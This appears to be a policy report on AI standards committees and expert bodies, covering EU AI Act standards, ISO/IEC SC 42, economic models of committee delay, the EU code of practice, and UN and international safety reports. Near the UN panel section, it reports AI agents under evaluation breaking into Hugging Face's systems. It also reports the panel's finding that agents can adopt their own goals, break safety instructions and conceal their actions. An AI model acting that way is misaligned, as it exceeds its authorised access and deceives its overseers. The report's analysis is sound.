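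The Commission could put pressure on the committee because the Act lets it write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if standards are late or inadequate. Companies that follow these rules get the same presumption of compliance as those that follow the standards. But under a recital of the Act, the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. The threat of replacing the committee's work was therefore weak. In October 2026, the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules on when it may use common specifications.

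The deadline still seems to have sped up the work. It led CEN and CENELEC to add resources and change their procedures, and EN 18286 was ready before the revised date. A committee with no deadline might have taken the usual six years. But the deadline did not bind the committee, because lawmakers preferred to postpone the duties rather than impose them without standards.

The new dates don't depend on the standards, so another postponement would need another change in the law. Companies will have had EN 18286 for almost 17 months when the first duties begin in December 2027. If the risk management standard appears in March 2027 as forecast, they will have eight months to apply it, about half the time originally planned.

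## How do global standards committees work, and what slows them?

SC 42 developed ISO/IEC 42001, the global standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and the IEC, set up SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan*, 2024). SC 42 works in much the same way as JTC 21, but no legislature is waiting for its standards.

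Each national standards body has one seat. Participating members must vote on drafts and can send experts to write them, while observing members mainly follow the work. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers. The United States and China both participate. Another 29 organisations have liaison status, which lets them comment and send experts but not vote. They include Consumers International, the OECD and MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks. The European Commission, whose AI Office belongs to the Network, is the only Network member with liaison status. Staff of the other institutes could still join through their national body.

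### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC replaced their separate supplements with a single set of rules on 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026). The stages below follow the new rules (ISO/IEC, 2026). SC 42 wrote its best-known standards under earlier rules, which had the same thresholds for the enquiry vote.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed | What the draft needs to move on |
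|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the votes, and experts from at least five members that voted yes |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | No fixed period | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | Members comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus among participating members |
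| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final vote | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds as at enquiry |
| Publication | ISO and IEC staff correct errors | 6 weeks | Nothing further |

The chair can skip the committee draft if the experts already agree. A draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes can also skip the final vote.

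Abstentions don't count in the two late votes, and neither do negative votes cast without technical reasons. Suppose only 30 participating members vote. If 20 vote yes and 10 vote no, the draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. Eight votes against are enough to block it, so neither the United States nor China can do so alone. The two-thirds rule matters only when many countries outside the committee also vote. If participating members split 13 to 7 in favor and 20 other countries all vote yes, only 17.5% of all votes are against, but the draft fails because fewer than two-thirds of the participating members voted yes.

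Before these votes, the committee's leaders decide whether there is consensus. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection from an important group, but if they fail, they may record the objection and carry on. The objectors can then appeal. If the leaders are unsure whether members agree on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

A project that has not reached its final vote within 36 months is cancelled automatically, unless it receives the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months. The comment period and the enquiry vote take only about 20 weeks. The committee has the rest of the time to write the text and answer comments, and it must respond to every one.

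If members can't agree in time, they can instead publish a Technical Specification, a less formal document that needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes. Two specifications may offer rival solutions to the same problem, which ends the argument but leaves users to choose between them.

### SC 42's record on four documents

SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020. By 2026, iTeh Standards' catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed 45. The four documents most relevant to AI safety cover management, risk, auditing and testing.

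ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. British commenters had until 2 January 2023 to respond to the enquiry draft, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub. The final draft followed on 22 September, and ISO and the IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The process therefore took almost another year after most of the writing was done.

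Companies use ISO/IEC 42001 to show customers that they manage AI carefully. BSI, the British standards body, has certified several businesses, including KPMG Australia. The standard therefore scores 3 on the scale from 0 to 4. When the standard was published, Japan's economy ministry, METI, forecast that it would make international trade in AI systems easier. Slovenia's standards body, SIST, published it as a European standard in May 2026, according to its *Information technology* (2026). The European standard has no legal effect under the AI Act unless the European Commission cites it.

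ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors who certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. It appeared on 7 July 2025, more than 18 months after the standard it supports, so early certifiers had to work without it. Its catalogue entry gives a due date of 28 February 2025, which would make the standard just over four months late (ISO/IEC, 2025). The final draft came out on 5 February and had entered the publication stage by 17 April, according to the draft's own entry (ISO/IEC, 2025). No one could make technical changes during the remaining 11 weeks, so disagreement can't explain all of the delay. The standard is a published method, so it scores at least 2.

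ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. The 42119 series on testing AI is closest to the institutes' work, and its overview of testing appeared in 2025 as a Technical Specification. Both also score at least 2.

Little of this helps an evaluator decide whether a frontier model, one of the most advanced available, is dangerous. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a developer has procedures for assessing risk, but not how well its next model can plan a cyberattack. SC 42 also covers much more than frontier models. Its programme includes basic concepts, data, trustworthiness and applications, and committees on railways, lifts and photography follow its work (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

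The timetable is a further obstacle. If SC 42 had accepted a project on testing frontier models in November 2024, when three institutes ran their pilot, a 36-month limit would have allowed the final vote to come as late as November 2027. A standard could still usefully cover things that change slowly, such as how to report uncertainty, but a list of specific test questions would probably be out of date by then.

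### A simple model of delay

Economists often describe a deadlocked committee as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) first applied the idea to standards, and concluded that committees are more likely than markets to settle on one standard but take longer.

In the simplest model, two sides each want the committee to adopt their proposal. For each side, winning is worth d more than losing, and each month of waiting reduces its payoff by c. The sides can't compromise, but either can give in at any time.

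Consider one side's choice between giving in now and holding out a little longer. Waiting costs c per month. It also brings a chance that the other side gives in, which would be worth d. If that chance is high, waiting is clearly worthwhile. If it is low, giving in now is better. A side is willing to do either only when the cost and the expected gain are equal. If the other side gives in at a rate of λ per month, this means that

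λ × d = c, so λ = c/d

The same reasoning applies to the other side. Since either side can end the deadlock, it ends at a combined rate of 2c/d, and the average wait is the inverse of that rate:

expected delay = d/(2c)

If the stakes, d, are 12 and c is 1, each side gives in at a rate of one-twelfth per month. The combined rate is one-sixth, so the average wait is six months. Doubling the stakes to 24 doubles the wait to a year. Some disputes last much longer than the average. With the original stakes, the chance that neither side has given in after t months is e^(−t/6), or about 37% after six months and 14% after a year.

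Over an average wait of six months, each side loses 6, so together they lose 12, the full value of winning. If each side lost twice as much per month, the dispute would last only three months on average, but each would still lose 6. Pressuring delegates can therefore help the people waiting for a standard without reducing the participants' losses.

The model leaves out much of what committees do. Members can combine two proposals or trade a concession on one clause for support on another. There are usually more than two sides, and a vote may end the argument. Time spent arguing can also improve a draft, but in the model it is pure waste. If everyone knows that one side will never give in, the other may as well give in immediately, and there is no delay.

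The formula depends especially on the assumption that waiting hurts both sides. A company that would rather have no standard loses nothing when the committee stalls, so it has no reason to give in. The formula then predicts an endless wait that only a vote or an outside decision can end.

### Evidence from internet standards

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) tests whether commercial conflict slows agreement in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules that let computers communicate over the internet. In the 1990s the IETF changed from a mostly academic group into one where companies had much to gain or lose.

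Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and analysed the 2,601 that went through at least one revision. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list with addresses ending in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A high ratio suggests that firms are more likely to have products that depend on the group's decisions.

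Commercial groups might choose harder problems, so a link between this share and delay would not show that commercial interests cause the delay. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards, such as experimental ideas and advice on implementation. These documents go through the same review, often in the same working groups, but companies have less reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

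Each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the process for standards, relative to the comparison group. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he accounted for authors moving controversial drafts off the standards track.

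The effect was strongest for technologies closest to applications, where innovation was fastest and companies had the most to protect. It was weaker in areas such as routing, where the main protocols were well established. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer than the comparison group. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since they usually worked on only one or two standards and had no patents to trade.

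This is good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees, though a mailing list measures conflict only roughly, and standards may be harder to write than the documents they were compared with. Documents with little at stake still took, on average, more than three-quarters as long as standards, so routine writing and review accounted for most of the time. Simcoe doesn't claim that working faster would have been better, because a longer argument may produce a better standard.

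### When should a neutral party end the wait?

Farrell and Simcoe's theoretical paper *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012) examines that trade-off. In their model, each side knows how good its own proposal is but not how good the other one is. Both sides benefit more from a better standard, so the side with the weaker proposal has less reason to hold out. It gives in first, so waiting selects the better proposal.

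How long this takes depends on vested interest, which they define as

v = (W − L)/L

The side with the weaker proposal gives in quickly if the winner and loser would get almost equal shares of the standard's value. If the winner would get far more, even sides with mediocre proposals hold out, and the harm from the delay can outweigh the benefit of choosing the better proposal.

A neutral party who can't judge the proposals can then help by picking one at random, but should first wait long enough for the weakest to drop out. Let q be the quality of a proposal whose sponsor is about to give in, and G(q) the average quality of all proposals at least that good. Waiting remains worthwhile as long as

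G(q) > (1 + v)q

The neutral party should step in sooner when the sides have more at stake. Suppose proposals are equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. If winning is worth twice as much as losing, v is 1, and the neutral party should step in once sponsors of proposals below about 33 would have given in. If winning is worth five times as much, v is 4 and the cut-off falls to about 11. If each month of delay reduces a standard's value by 1%, the best time to step in is after about 12 months in the first case and 5 in the second.

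Instead of a coin toss, Farrell and Simcoe suggest using a neutral party, such as a member with a casting vote, a large customer, or a government agency that will choose by a certain date unless the industry agrees first. They also recommend reducing what the winner gains. ISO and IEC rules do this to some extent by normally requiring holders of patents needed for a standard to offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

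Choosing openly at random between proposals would be hard to defend, and companies might refuse to follow the result. It could also encourage them to submit weak proposals, hoping to get lucky. Standards bodies have other reasons to keep looking for consensus. Nottingham, who writes about internet standards, points out that consensus leaves less room to manipulate votes, and that American, European and world trade rules all favour it.

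### Does the pattern fit AI committees?

Simcoe could measure commercial influence because the IETF's mailing lists are public. Reading SC 42's working documents requires an account, so outsiders can't repeat his analysis there. There is little evidence on who takes part in AI committees, and JTC 21's survey of its own experts measures their numbers rather than their influence.

SC 42's liaisons include consumer and trade union organisations as well as industry groups, but taking part is expensive. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company would spend $50,000 a year on each standards organisation it joined. Such costs favour companies that expect to gain from the standard over groups that represent a wider public.

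The type of standard probably matters more than the share of committee members who represent companies. A management standard like ISO/IEC 42001 sets similar procedures for every developer, so none of them gains much from a particular wording. A standard that required a specific safety test would benefit some companies more clearly than others. If one company's model scored 90 on that test and a rival's scored 60, the rival would have good reason to argue for a different test.

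SC 42's record is consistent with this model. It produced a full standard on management, while its overview of testing is a Technical Specification. In Europe, JTC 21 finished its quality management standard before its risk standard. But testing and risk are also harder subjects, and committees can choose a Technical Specification because a field is still developing. Technical difficulty alone would produce the order the model predicts, so we can't tell from the order whether difficulty or the model's mechanism caused the delays.

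Most members of SC 42 come from countries without a leading AI developer, so they could act as neutral parties whose votes decide disputes between countries that have one. They are less likely to be neutral if employees of the same multinational companies sit in several national delegations.

The 36-month limit is a weaker remedy than the one Farrell and Simcoe describe, because no neutral party chooses between the proposals when it expires. The project ends, and members can propose it again and resume the same argument. A company that prefers to have no standard benefits from cancellation. Cancellation would appeal less to such a company if there were a credible substitute, such as a regulator ready to write its own rule. SC 42 has no such regulator, and the one overseeing JTC 21's work has shown little sign of stepping in.

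## How did expert groups with fixed dates perform?

SC 42 has deadlines, but nobody can choose between rival texts when its members disagree. Farrell and Simcoe suggested having a neutral party decide by a set date unless the participants agree first. Three groups of AI experts have worked in roughly this way. One wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, another writes the International AI Safety Report, and the third is a UN scientific panel. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report came out shortly before the 2026 meetings they were supposed to inform, but the code came out ten weeks after its legal deadline.

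### Nine months to write a code

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Companies that provide them have legal duties under the AI Act, and those with the most advanced models have extra ones. The Act describes these duties only in broad terms, and the code of practice explains how to meet them. The code is voluntary, so a company can sign it or show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

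Article 56 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, required a code by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, when the duties began, the Commission could write common rules itself.

The EU AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. They could comment on drafts in meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs and vice-chairs then wrote the next version. AI companies also had separate workshops with the chairs. AI Office staff coordinated the discussions and documented the outcomes.

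| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | The working groups start |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline passes |
| 10 July 2025 | The chairs deliver the final code |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and member states publish their assessment of the code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin |
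| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was 69 days late, but it came 23 days before companies had to comply. Only 13 experts wrote the text, though many more people took part. The number of participants is uncertain. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament, cite nearly 1,400 in the first round of drafting, while the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives over 1,000 in all.

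The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, aren't on the list either.

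### What the safety chapter requires of evaluations

The chairs wrote the safety chapter for a small group of companies. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they assumed the extra duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and wanted the Commission to update the threshold.

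Before releasing such a model, a signatory must look for systemic risks, including four that the chapter requires every signatory to consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. For each risk, the company tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The code requires signatories to use risk models of this kind, but the Network's members couldn't agree on whether evaluations should use them.

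The company, not the AI Office, sets its limits for acceptable risk. For example, it might decide that a model able to break into a well-defended network without human help would need much stronger safeguards. If tests show that a new model can do this, or comes too close, the company must hold the model back until it has added those safeguards and reassessed the risk. The AI Office receives a report with the company's reasoning.

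Several of the rules for testing deal with problems that the institutes had met in their own tests.

| Problem in the institutes' tests | Rule in the safety chapter |
|---|---|
| A plain prompt can make a model look less able than it is | Testers must draw out abilities at least as well as likely attackers could |
| American and British testers had little time with unreleased models | Testers need enough time; for most risks and methods, 20 business days or more is suitable |
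| Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do | Testers get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate |
| Software faults lowered some scores | Testers get engineering support to find and fix bugs |
| Outsiders couldn't repeat tests of unnamed models | Tests must be reproducible |

A company must also have qualified outsiders test the model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one that has already passed a full assessment, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days counts as a search. The second exception could matter because few people do this kind of work. A company that uses it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

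After release, the company must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. This is a firmer right than most institutes in the Network have, though the company chooses the evaluators using criteria it publishes.

The chapter also requires companies drawing up their list of risks to consider relevant information from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. It gives the Network as an example, so outside users could take up the Network's work.

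### The code since August 2026

For its first year, the code relied on cooperation. The AI Office talked to companies about how they assessed risks, and a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, discussed how to apply the code consistently. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. But it still calls talks "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and may use its powers when talks aren't sufficient.

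The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents companies that received such requests, takes them as a sign that the office now expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

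*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. A company that has signed the code has already described many of these practices to the AI Office, so officials can compare its answers with its earlier reports.

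Checking whether the answers are true takes more staff. When enforcement began, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit. They had also suggested copying the British institute, which pays technical staff far more than government usually does and sends recruiters to California. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, signatories including three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

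METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, based its example safety policy for AI developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the code's safety chapter. The code scores 4, the top grade on the scale from 0 to 4, because the Commission and the member states accept it as a way to show compliance with the law. The only other output to reach that grade so far is the European standard on quality management.

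### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, asked for a regular scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it, and the British institute hosts its secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The writers published two short updates in autumn 2025 because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report.

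The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), its findings were to inform the summit that India hosted later that month. In 220 pages with 1,451 references, Bengio and colleagues cover what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it brings and how well current safeguards work. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes in its summary that this edition has a narrower focus, on emerging risks at the frontier.

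Governments contribute by nominating advisers, which commits them to very little. The more than 100 experts who worked on the 2026 edition, led by Bengio, had the final say, so governments couldn't remove passages they disliked. A country's presence on the list of nominators therefore doesn't mean its government accepts the findings.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. This avoids the subject governments would be most likely to disagree on. A country that opposes regulation can nominate an adviser without appearing to support it.

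The report's influence is hard to trace. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among policy experts. Some of them thought that international meetings were converging on a common set of AI risks, partly because of this report and the UN panel's. The discussion was confidential, so the summary does not name the speakers or any government that changed a policy. The report scores 2 as a published set of findings, but it may well deserve a 3, since officials who use such a report to prepare for a meeting rarely say so in public.

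### The UN panel's four months

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 member states could discuss the panel's findings. According to Fudan University, the panel brings scattered research together into a common factual base, and the Dialogue deals with policy.

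The panel's 40 members come from every region of the world and serve in a personal capacity. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the members' confirmation, he said the panel aimed to deliver its first report before the Dialogue in July, according to Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance*.

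The panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026 and released its report 120 days later, on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members finished in that time partly because they attempted less. They called the report preliminary, and a comprehensive one is to follow. The preliminary report is 59 pages long, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. That is little more than a quarter of the length of Bengio's other report, although it covers a wider range of subjects. Besides safety, it deals with the economy, human rights, culture and child safety.

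Tanner and colleagues highlight two of its findings. The first is that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The second is that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind.

Less than three months later, on 21 September, the panel published a second document, a brief about an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief came out the week world leaders gathered in New York. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a harmful goal, the ability to pursue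 it and an environment that allowed it. The panel had previously planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance tools work. It could evidently take up an urgent subject without waiting for a new mandate, though to do so it published an "advance unedited version".

Both documents score 2. Governments received the first one at the Dialogue in Geneva, but this doesn't count as outside use because the Dialogue belongs to the same UN process. Some participants in the July discussion thought the report had widened the UN's debate on AI beyond helping poorer countries build capacity, to include safety and security. Others found the Geneva meeting too abstract. The United States sent only a working-level official, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

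### Shared features

The three groups had similar working arrangements but produced different kinds of document.

| | EU code | International AI Safety Report (2026) | UN panel's first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could settle the text | 13 chairs and vice-chairs | Independent experts led by one chair | 40 members with two co-chairs |
| Staff support | The EU AI Office | A secretariat at the British institute | Less clear |
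| What fixed the date | A law | A summit in India | A UN meeting in Geneva |
| Delivery | 69 days late | Earlier in the month of the summit | 5 days before the meeting |
| Content | Commitments that companies can sign | Evidence | Evidence |
| Policy recommendations | The whole text tells companies what to do | None | None |
| Grade | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Staff support is the least certain of the common features. The UN's June announcement describes a joint secretariat for the Dialogue but doesn't show who did the panel's drafting and research. The groups also differed in who had the authority to settle the text. Bengio clearly leads the International AI Safety Report, while the UN panel's findings are a consensus of 40 people. But these people speak for themselves, so they don't have to ask a ministry before agreeing on wording.

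Bengio also helped lead all three efforts. Besides serving as chair of one report and co-chair of the other, he chaired one of the working groups that wrote the code's safety chapter. His reputation may have attracted good writers and reassured governments, so a similar group under a less famous chair might do worse. Because he led both reports, their agreement on which risks matter is weaker evidence than agreement between reports with different leaders would be.

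### Did the experts gain time by removing vetoes?

The code is fairly comparable to the European standards for the AI Act. Both are meant to help companies comply with that law, the Commission oversaw both, and their deadlines were two days apart. The code was ten weeks late, and the first standard was more than 14 months late. In JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, an important interest group can hold up a draft with a sustained objection, and national bodies then vote on the draft. In the code's working groups, an objector could only try to persuade the chairs.

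The chairs had other advantages, though. They began after the Act was final, whereas the Commission had requested the standards 14 months before the Act was published. They also wrote a single document with 40 measures, and could leave much of it open. A harmonised standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, but the safety chapter repeatedly calls for companies to do what is "appropriate", "adequate" or "state-of-the-art". The chairs saved some time only by postponing work, because someone has to settle later what these words mean. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, mainly addresses how to interpret one of the code's commitments, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk.

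In December 2024, while the process was still under way, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, called it rushed in a statement that Marcelin and Apraxine link to. The Commission responds that the drafting was inclusive and transparent, with three rounds of comments and regular contact with member states. JTC 21 could make the same claim about its public enquiries, so the two processes differed mainly in how they handled objections once raised.

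States and companies kept some power over the code, but only once it was finished. Member states' representatives had to help assess whether it was adequate. If the Commission wants to make the code generally valid across the EU, a committee of national experts can reject this by a qualified majority. Each company could refuse to sign, as Meta did, without stopping the others. Moving vetoes to the end saves time as long as most parties accept the result. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also refused, the chairs would have finished on about the same date, but the code would have been far less useful.

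The UN panel faces a similar problem with governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues that scientific panels need both freedom from political influence and acceptance by governments, and lose authority if they don't balance the two. Experts may write faster if they can ignore a government's objections, but that government can then disregard their work.

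### Did they soften the text instead?

Critics can also argue that the experts kept to their dates by giving in on difficult points. The code did become less demanding in some respects. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs left out performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something specific to measure, and said the final version would too. They said they had sharpened the commitments on reporting instead. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and the final safety chapter has 10, but this proves little by itself because the chairs could have merged commitments without weakening them.

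A better test is what happened to the measure that companies resisted most, mandatory outside assessment before release. During the last round of drafting, the think tank interface wrote that this had arguably been the most contentious measure and that industry opposition was growing. It stayed in the final text with the two exceptions. The drafters seem to have compromised rather than given in, though how much they conceded depends on how often companies claim they couldn't find an evaluator.

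The chairs acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Industry thought the chairs had conceded too little. CCIA said the final code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). Civil society groups acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied.

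In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the way the panel avoids politics is itself political. He objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He quotes with approval a passage on page 38 that traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", but thinks that much of the rest of the report undermines it. He fears that if governments copy the definition into their laws, those laws will also overlook the people responsible.

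The co-chairs chose not to make recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work on evidence. That is a reasonable reply to critics who say the panel should have told governments what to do. Guterres did so himself at the launch, where he urged governments not to wait, according to the United Nations. But the co-chairs' reason doesn't address Salvaggio's objection to how the panel describes the facts.

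The panel's September brief suggests that its members don't always choose mild language. They wrote that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done, and they named the company involved. The brief doesn't demand that any particular government or company address the problem, and 40 experts from every region might have needed much longer than two months to agree on such a demand.

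## What became of the transatlantic council, the Global Partnership on AI and US-China talks?

The expert groups, standards committees and testing institutes discussed so far are all still operating. Comparing only these could mislead, because bodies that failed may have had the same features. Three other efforts stalled or lost their independence. The EU and the United States let a joint council lapse, and the Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD's AI work. The United States and China held one official dialogue on AI in 2024 and no second one until September 2026.

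### A transatlantic glossary

The EU and the United States created the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021 to discuss trade disputes and coordinate policy on new technologies. US cabinet members and two vice-presidents of the European Commission led it. Officials from existing departments prepared its meetings in ten working groups.

In December 2022 the council published a roadmap for AI. The two sides planned to agree on shared terms, cooperate on international standards, track existing and emerging risks, and create a common collection of metrics and methods for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy.

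Shared terms can prevent confusion. If American testers use "bias" to mean any systematic error and European testers use it to mean unfair treatment of a group, a product can pass one test and fail the other. The council's experts published definitions of 65 terms in May 2023 and a revised list in April 2024. They also mapped the standards projects each side took part in. The council does not seem to have published the collection of metrics or the risk tracker. On the scale from 0 to 4, the roadmap scores 1 and the glossary scores 2.

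Neither side depended on the glossary. European lawmakers were already writing definitions into the AI Act, and they based the most important one, of an AI system, on the OECD's. In the United States, NIST's framework for managing AI risks was voluntary, so no company had to reconcile its terms with European ones.

The ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024, in Leuven, Belgium. They announced a dialogue between the EU AI Office and the American safety institute, and planned to spend the rest of the year asking businesses and others about the council's future. Both sides then held elections. The council did not meet again under the new American government, which was soon negotiating tariffs with the EU.

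### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel that would assess AI much as the UN's climate panel assesses climate science. The Global Partnership on AI grew out of this idea and began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States, India and the EU. It mostly ran projects. Experts from universities, companies and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

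The partnership had more support than the transatlantic council. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and expert centres in Montreal and Paris helped the working groups. Canada and Quebec pledged up to C$15 million over five years for the Montreal centre, while the French research institute Inria ran the one in Paris. Members also held a yearly summit, where the experts presented their results.

The experts published dozens of reports, on subjects from data trusts to AI in climate policy. These score 2, though one proposal may deserve a higher score. In 2023, some of the experts recommended requiring developers of generative AI to provide a reliable way of detecting its output before releasing it. The AI Act now requires providers to mark such output so that machines can detect it. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such rule, so the experts could have influenced its addition. But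 American companies also promised the White House in 2023 that they would develop watermarks, so European lawmakers could have found the idea elsewhere.

Critics doubted that the partnership had much influence. Governments had no duty to respond to its recommendations, and its work overlapped heavily with the OECD's. The OECD had adopted AI principles in 2019 and opened an online policy observatory a few months before the partnership began. In July 2024 the partnership's 29 members agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI programme. The merged body kept the partnership's name and had 44 members, all on equal terms.

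### One meeting in Geneva

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their representatives met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a "mismatch" because the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risks, while China saw them as a way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier talks on climate.

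Accounts of the US-China talks differ even on their main subject. Brookings describes a meeting about military uses of AI, whereas Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) mentions AI's risks and global governance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

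In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The understanding is a statement of intent, which scores 1. A second round of the Geneva talks never took place.

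### New talks inside the trade negotiations

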